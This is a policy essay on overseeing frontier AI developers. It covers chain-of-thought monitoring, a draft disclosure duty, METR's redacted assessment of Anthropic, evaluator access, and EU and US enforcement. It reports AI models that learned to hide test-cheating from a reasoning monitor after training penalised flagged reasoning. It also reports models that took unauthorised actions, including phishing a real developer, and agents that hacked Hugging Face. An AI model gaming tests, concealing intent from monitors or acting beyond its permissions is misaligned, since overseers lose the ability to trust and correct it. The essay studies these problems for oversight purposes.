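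Human overseers and monitoring programs read the written reasoning of reasoning models for signs of trouble. A model that intends to cheat on a programming task may write that it is going to, sometimes explicitly. This check is far from complete, because a model can leave things out of its reasoning, but it is one of the few ways to see a bad plan before the model carries it out.

Training can make this check unreliable. If a developer penalises a model during reinforcement learning for writing about cheating, the model can raise its score by cheating less, or by cheating just as much without writing about it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model training on programming tasks had learned to make tests pass without solving the problems, and a second model could detect this by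 reading its reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning that the second flagged, it eventually learned to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning.

An overseer who reads reasoning with no sign of misbehaviour therefore needs to know whether training pushed the model to write reasoning that looks that way, because nobody can tell from the text alone. Such reasoning is some evidence of good behaviour if training didn't push for it, but may be evidence of very little if it did.

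DeepSeek shows that a company can disclose which rewards it applied to a model's reasoning. According to its R1 paper, one reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning in a single language, and the reward for safety covered the reasoning as well as the final answer. For helpfulness, DeepSeek scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. Those few lines give an overseer reason to be cautious about reading R1's reasoning for signs of harmful intent, and they would save a competitor very little work. The Transparency Index has no indicator for this kind of disclosure. It does cover whether users can see a model's intermediate text, which is useful but separate.

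There are some objections to making such a disclosure compulsory. A yes-or-no question would also cover rewards for writing in one language or being brief, which affect the reasoning but usually have innocent purposes. It would miss a developer that deleted all the suspicious examples from its fine-tuning data, or trained a student model on a teacher's cleaned-up reasoning, because that developer could truthfully deny rewarding or penalising any reasoning. An answer of "no" may also lead people to trust the reasoning more than they should, since reasoning can be misleading without any such pressure.

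The technique may also disappear. A law about "chain-of-thought text" would mean nothing for a model that reasons in internal numbers, although overseers would then have even more reason to worry. It makes more sense to write the duty around what overseers lose, whatever the cause. A draft might require each large frontier developer to state, for every model it releases or uses extensively itself:

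1. Whether it relies on any record of the model's reasoning, plans or internal activity to detect unsafe behaviour, and if not, what it relies on instead.
2. Whether any part of training, intended or accidental, favoured or discouraged particular content in that record, whether directly or through the choice of training examples.
3. The purpose of that influence and roughly how much of the training it affected.
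4. How it tested whether the model can behave unsafely without the record showing it, and what it found.
5. Whether the record shows less of the model's activity than it did for the developer's previous model.

The developer would correct the statement within 30 days of learning that it was wrong.

The word "record" would cover written reasoning, messages between AI agents, and any future tools for reading a model's internal numbers. "Favoured or discouraged" would cover rewards, penalties, edited examples and distillation without naming any of them. The disclosure needs to include accidents because a mistake in the training software could expose the reasoning to a reward meant only for the answer, and the model would still learn from it.

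For R1, the draft would require DeepSeek to report both the language reward and the safety reward, and to say what each was for. A developer that deleted suspicious examples would have to report that too. If a company moved to a model that reasoned in numbers nobody could read, it would have to say under the last item that the readable record had shrunk or vanished, even if it had never penalised anything in the model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends something close to the fourth item. It recommends that developers measure how well others can monitor their models' reasoning and publish the results.

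The draft would still allow developers to train on reasoning, which can have good uses, such as keeping abusive language out of text that users will see. It would apply to every large developer at once, so no company would suffer for being the only one to disclose. Most of the required answers are factual, so an American court would be more likely to uphold the requirement than one that made companies state their philosophy.

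The answers to the first, second and fifth items could be public, since they would fit in a paragraph and reveal almost nothing about how to build a model. The test results are more sensitive, because a detailed account of how a model hid its intentions from a monitor would help people who want to train a model to do that. The developer could publish a summary of them and send the full version to an authority.

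## Checking what developers disclose and what they keep confidential

A developer required to disclose facts about its training can leave things out or get them wrong, and readers usually can't tell. Somebody with access to the company's records has to check. Outside evaluators, public authorities and the company's own employees can each do part of this work. The most detailed example so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

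### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI itself, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, the amount of computing used in each area of training, internal surveys, and counts of the code its teams produced. METR could also see which employees the company credited with past progress. It held about 15 interviews, on topics fixed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's list of this material and its admission that in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.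 Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D. Such help shortens an outsider's work by months, but it also means that the people METR was checking partly shaped the evidence it saw.

The main measurement is fairly simple. Anthropic combines its models' results on many tests into one score, using its own version of an index designed by Epoch AI. METR compared how fast that score rose before and after October 2025:

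$$\frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}} \approx 1.9$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. METR also drew on evidence it could not publish and judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because the index may be misleading.

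METR estimated a higher acceleration than Anthropic had because it could include unreleased models. Anthropic's own report on the released model Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company had finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. As thezvi points out, an outsider looking only at the public models could still argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The confidential scores made that argument very hard to defend.

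Anthropic could have been using more training compute every year, as leading developers generally do, but METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused its models to improve faster. This is a problem for the laws that select developers by compute, because an official who watched only compute would have missed the acceleration.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). As a rough illustration, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025.

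The evidence for that share is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought, and because making employees faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

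METR acknowledged that it could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. gw raised a similar objection to METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects, and further automation could speed up progress again. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

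### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, shows that METR used all of these rights. METR stated that most of its best evidence was missing and added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

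The public version therefore relies heavily on the benchmark index. It omits the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for predicting what happens next. thezvi reads METR as implying that it published only the part of its argument it was free to make, and that the confidential argument is stronger. That is plausible, but readers cannot confirm it.

METR explained that the redactions were a serious loss because much of the redacted evidence allowed several reasonable interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. The conclusion depended on how a small group of people weighed ambiguous evidence, and they disagreed among themselves. Readers would have lost little if it had depended on one clear measurement, because METR could have confirmed the number. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for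 such an important question. Readers cannot do the checking that Onora O'Neill thought sensible trust requires, so they have to decide whether to trust METR.

The right to comment on redactions is still worth having. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. In November, METR had to state nearly the opposite about another report. Readers can compare the two statements to see which report to treat with more caution.

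Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving rivals a roadmap, and called them a trade-off the company was still assessing. He also stressed that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, ETV Bharat reported.

His roadmap argument is a good reason to hide what caused the acceleration, since a competitor that learned which uses of AI had helped most could copy them. It is a much weaker reason to hide the size of the acceleration, which a competitor could do little with beyond trying harder. Anthropic seems to have agreed, because it published the 1.7x figure in its report on Haiku 5.5.

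METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, and neither reason excuses that. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report described the company's research as significantly faster with AI's help than without it, but not yet twice as fast. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report covered events only up to 15 July, which may explain some of the gap between it and METR's estimate for October. The early cutoff is a less convincing explanation for the understatement, because METR had also read the private version of the same report.

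Readers could not have discovered the problem by comparing published figures. "Not yet twice as fast" is compatible with 1.9, and the two figures measure different things. One compares research with and without AI, while the other compares the past year with earlier years. The size of the acceleration also mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the evidence showed the company had already crossed it. A report that understates the pace could delay the precautions the company has promised to take.

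McCandlish's position would be easier to accept if someone who answers to the public had read the unredacted report. That person could check whether a deletion protected a method or hid an embarrassing number. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. thezvi agrees, and thinks legislators should also ask for the full METR report.

### A review that accepted the conclusion and rejected the argument

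METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, after reviewing part of the company's February risk report. In it, Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not given enough evidence to show it.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought that Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answer choices that were too coarse and framed the questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found a bigger gap in the reasoning: Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR went on to measure this kind of speedup at Anthropic in the autumn.

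METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published a second review that accounted for the expected changes. It told readers to rely on the original review, which preserves a public record of what had been wrong.

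Outside review can correct a miscounted survey or a missing step in an argument, even if everyone agrees on the conclusion. It is worse at finding what a company has left out. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR saw some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to exclude it.

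### The weaknesses of invited evaluators

For an evaluator such as METR, relying on AI companies for access to their models is probably a greater threat to independence than money, the more familiar concern. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR lives on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, but does accept access to companies' models and free tokens for using them. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Access is harder to replace, because a group that studies unreleased models cannot continue if the companies stop providing them. METR's May review suggests that it is willing to displease those companies, but a newer organisation with fewer allies might be more careful. A legislature could make developers pay into a common fund and let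 a public authority choose which evaluator examines each developer.

What outside evaluators can check also depends on the terms a developer sets. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind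 of evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

These limits affect what evaluators can find. An evaluator who reads only the documents on an agreed list can check the company's claims against them, but evaluators need unplanned conversations to learn that there are other documents to ask for. The remedy is a legal right of access, so that refusing an evaluator has consequences. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would create licensed verifiers.

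Evaluators are also few compared with the companies they examine. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had six days in OpenAI's offices to investigate how its agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face in July, and they called their own investigation brief. One way to cope is to test a few precise claims instead of judging a whole company. Apollo will examine four, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

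1. Training did not reward models for undermining their developer's controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke models into doing so.
3. Models have not tried it during internal use.
4. Their reasoning would reveal an attempt.

OpenAI has also divided the work among the four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that follow post-training, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. This makes the work manageable, but none of the four will see everything, and a problem that no assignment covers may go unnoticed.

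Each additional evaluator is also another place secrets can leak from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies will cite such incidents, with some justification, when they limit access, so evaluators need to spend some of their money on security.

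Company control over publication is the weakness that has improved most. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR did not regard its early work with GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR did that work under confidentiality agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to disclose what it found. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is much better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

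Under another clause in the agreement, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This gives OpenAI a reason to answer, since a refusal could look worse than an awkward fact. The agreement is less helpful if the two sides disagree about whether a deletion protects a secret or hides a bad result. An arbitrator whom both sides trust could settle such a dispute quickly, and a public authority could do so with more legitimacy.

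### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak was METR's main technical contact. They had also led the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

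Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denied doing so. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it afterwards. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports all three accounts and notes that METR declined to comment.

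OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints the statement, in which OpenAI gives no details of the breach because it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

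Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, and an employee whose job includes sharing some information can still mishandle it. But the episode could discourage contact with evaluators even if OpenAI's account is true. Its remaining employees know that two colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs, and they don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with such groups. OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its November agreement with Apollo makes the rules clearer, though it does so by having OpenAI approve in advance which employees may talk freely.

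### European powers and the first requests

A public authority, unlike an evaluator, can examine a model without the company's invitation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, the office can demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines. As a last resort, it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and they would get their access through the Commission rather than from the company.

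The Commission first used these powers that same month, almost certainly on 24 August. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, gives that date, a Monday, and so does *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests for information to 29 August. That is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent them that week.

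In one set of requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how they monitored use after release, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they responded to evaluators' recommendations. The questions about evaluators are useful because they let an authority compare companies' arrangements, which an evaluator under contract to one company can't easily do.

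Another set of requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and the public summaries of training content. These companies had not published a summary or had not answered the Commission's informal questions. Blankvoort and colleagues had found the same gap in March, before the Commission could impose fines. The number of requests in August suggests that many developers had waited for enforcement to begin.

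The Commission called each of these letters a "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies must answer, but if one doesn't, the Commission first sends a further request and can then fine it for failing to respond. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

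The Commission has not named the recipients, and the requests do not appear to have led to a fine yet. That isn't surprising after little more than three months, since officials have to read the answers and decide what to ask next. But it means the public knows less about the outcome than about METR's assessment, even though the Commission has far more power.

Authorities also need to know what to ask. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and METR also gives it technical help.

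An authority with its own testers can publish damaging findings quickly, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done. In late July the institute, a government body, was testing models' hacking abilities when the models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and sent phishing emails to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to Wright, the institute's security team noticed the traffic and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute published a report naming the models on 4 August, within about a week of the tests. Few evaluators working under company contracts could have published such a finding so quickly.

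American states can also sue developers. In mid-November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, including the Hugging Face attack. A lawsuit lets the state demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but only after something has gone wrong, and it may take years.

### Channels for employees

Employees may notice a misleading report long before an evaluator or an official does. The AI Office has set up a confidential online tool for people who work with AI providers to report suspected breaches. Any member of the public can file a complaint about matters that the office alone supervises, and companies that build products on another company's model have a separate channel.

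The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported was true. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove it did so for a reason other than the report. The law also protects people who go public, but mainly if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is immediate. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but it is doubtful how far European law would protect that engineer's job.

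California's SB 53 protects employees who report concerns, but only if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as a programmer who happens to see something alarming, may have to rely on older, more general laws. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

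SB 53 protects reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators. An OpenAI employee worried about a safety problem could therefore have more protection for telling the attorney general than for telling METR, even with METR working in the same building. A legislature could protect employees who answer questions from an evaluator the company has given access, as long as the evaluator must keep trade secrets. This would place little burden on the company, since the evaluator's contract already imposes similar duties.

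### Evaluator, authority and insider

| | Invited evaluator | Public authority | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | What the contract allows, sometimes including unreleased models | What it knows to ask for, within its legal powers | Daily work and internal discussions, but often only part of the company |
| Can publish | Its conclusions, with evidence that the company may redact | Its decisions and findings, without trade secrets | Very little without legal risk |
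| Can compel | Nothing | Documents, access, corrections and fines, depending on the law | Nothing, but a report can start an investigation |
| Main difficulty | It needs the next invitation | It may lack expertise or move slowly | They may lose their job |

Anthropic's August risk report shows how employees, officials and outside reviewers could complement one another. An employee who had read both the private and public versions could have noticed the understatement on the day the public version appeared. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it might have protected that employee for telling the attorney general. An official could have demanded the private version, but only after learning that it differed from the public one. METR found the discrepancy because Anthropic let it read both versions. It could tell the public about the problem but was not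 free to publish the evidence.

In a better arrangement, an employee would tell the authority which document matters, the authority would obtain it, and an evaluator with the right skills would compare the public and confidential versions. The authority would then decide how much the public may read. The AI Office already has a channel for tip-offs, the power to demand documents and the right to appoint outside experts. It has not yet shown how much of its findings it will make public, because the AI Act also requires it to protect companies' trade secrets.

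## Keeping the rules up to date

Even if a law covers the right developers, requires them to disclose the right facts and gives inspectors real powers, two years later it may fit only a training method that nobody uses any more. Scholars studied this problem in other technologies long before anyone trained a language model.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The American law professor Gary Marchant and his colleagues helped popularize the term "the pacing problem" with a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant thought the problem arose because legislators tend to write statutes as if technology will stand still, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower.

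David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, a government can change how it develops cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, jobs, factories and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

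A faster legislature would solve much of Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's. Even a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would have regulated the dust from early cars, because it could not have foreseen their more serious effects. Collingridge advised governments to rely less on forecasts, prefer decisions they could easily reverse, and keep looking for signs of mistakes. Disclosure helps governments find mistakes, but it can't make decisions easier to reverse. DeepSeek disclosed a great deal about how it trained R1, but no government could have recalled the copies that people had already downloaded.

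### How long the laws took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-3. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added some during the negotiations. The Commission could enforce these only from 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Between the proposal and that date, OpenAI released models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. A package of amendments in 2026 also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff.

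| Rule | Proposed | Enforceable | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |

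Lawmaking can be faster than it looks from the European figures. The proposal became law in August 2024, after 39 months. Legislators then chose to wait another 24 months before enforcement. The duties on general-purpose models applied after the first year, and the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring them only after the second. The delay to the high-risk rules was also a choice.

SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. California could move quickly partly because its legislature had already argued over the vetoed SB 1047, and partly because SB 53 lets companies write their own safety frameworks, which took less preparation than setting detailed technical standards would have.

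Even three months is a long time by the companies' standards. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October 2026. But a law has to change only when a new training method makes its wording ineffective, not whenever a company trains a model. Reasoning models would have made a law that counted only pretraining ineffective. They did not do this to SB 53, though distillation weakens it more. Changes this large in training methods seem to come every year or two, and some ways of making rules can keep up with that.

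### Why law falls behind, and how it might keep up

Procedure causes much of the delay. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". He is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, so he wasn't held up by a lack of technical knowledge.

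Another cause is that companies have most of the expertise. The European AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission wanted 38 more staff but had to wait for the EU's 2027 budget. Evidence also tends to arrive late. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, complained to Saxena that Congress was waiting for documented harm before it acted, as it had with social media.

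People who think law can keep up with new training methods usually want it to regulate results rather than methods. A duty to keep factory workers safe, for example, doesn't go out of date when the factory buys new machines. This approach works well when officials can measure the result, as they can with injuries, but less well for catastrophic risk. Because the catastrophe has never happened, somebody has to estimate how likely it is from evidence about the methods.

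A legislature can also start with a law meant mainly to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and publish the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies some power to check.

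A year after the governor signed the law, some of the risks it was meant to reveal had become real. AI models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and had broken into outside databases without permission. Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California needs more capable evaluators, must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state must also decide how much detail a safety framework should contain and which incident reports to prioritize.

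They treat SB 53 as a first step, and its usefulness does depend on what follows. The law does not oblige California to do anything more, however alarming the findings made under it. A legislature could fix that by deciding in advance which findings require action. For instance, it could give an agency 90 days to review the definitions once large developers report that reinforcement learning has passed half of their training compute. Legislators would then have settled part of the political argument before they knew which companies the outcome would hurt.

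The career moves of people who worked on the Carnegie report also show how few specialists there are to do this work. One of its writers has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and another to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the writers and had earlier proposed disclosure rules with Daniel Kokotajlo, has joined OpenAI.

### Five ways to update a rule

Legislators who expect a law to go out of date can decide in the law itself who may change it.

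| Method | Speed | Who decides | How voters can overturn it | How companies can capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Months | The European Commission | Through the European Parliament or national governments, which can block it | By lobbying officials on details that few others follow |
| Code of practice | About nine months for the EU's first | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Only indirectly, since no legislature votes on it | By supplying most of the knowledge, or refusing to sign |
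| Licensed private verifier | Days or weeks, once licensed | A private organisation | By electing people who will change the licensing rules | By choosing and paying the verifier |
| Scheduled review | Every year or two | An agency or legislature | By pressing for a change at a known date | By controlling the data under review |
| Expiry date | On the date | The legislature | By electing people who will renew it or let it lapse | By delaying the vote on renewal |

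A delegated act is a change that the European Commission may make to a law without passing a new one. The AI Act lets the Commission use delegated acts to change its compute threshold and to amend the annex that lists what providers must document about their training. The Commission could therefore require providers to document whether they trained on a model's written reasoning, without reopening the rest of the Act. The Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. That seems a good balance between speed and control, though the control depends on members of parliament noticing the change.

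Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in writing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models between September 2024 and July 2025. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts in charge. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the AI Act, but has to find another way to show that it does.

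Private verifiers appeal to people who think any public procedure will be too slow. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the idea. He argues that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work, and that the government should license competing verifiers who keep improving their methods. Competition might improve the methods, but because developers choose which verifier to hire, it might also reward the one who finds the least wrong. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008, because the banks whose mortgage securities they rated were paying them.

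Expiry dates suit Collingridge's advice, since they force a legislature to review its law. However, they favour whoever gains from the lapse, because that side only has to prevent a vote. The US ban on assault weapons expired in this way in 2004, although polls showed most Americans wanted to keep it. The Great American AI Act used an expiry date more cleverly. Its disclosure and auditing duties and its broadest limits on state laws would all have ended after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Because companies wanted the limits and safety groups wanted the duties, both would have had a reason to negotiate again.

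### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and closely follows its definition of catastrophic risk. It then divides developers into three tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months:

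- Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days.
- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would also register with the government, publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and normally send a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months.
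- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also retain a licensed verifier to assess it continuously and report at least every six months.

A test that counts spending covers well-funded newcomers that California's test misses, though a laboratory with no sales would still avoid the heavier duties. Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day of a violation would count separately.

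An auditor checks whether a company did what its framework promised, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because this standard concerns results, it won't go out of date when training methods change, but it is loose. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring benefits worth $30 billion and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in a thousand, an expected loss of $1 billion. The model passes, even if a cheap precaution would have removed most of the risk. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who bear the risk.

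Several details of the bill address problems that arose between METR and Anthropic. The verifier would have a legal right to unredacted records and staff interviews, and would send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The company could still redact the public version, but federal officials could read the original, and the Under Secretary could review a redaction that looked too broad. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to say so.

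Starting the system would take much longer. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, a company would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, and the first report could take another six months. That makes about two years, plus the time needed to grant the first licence.

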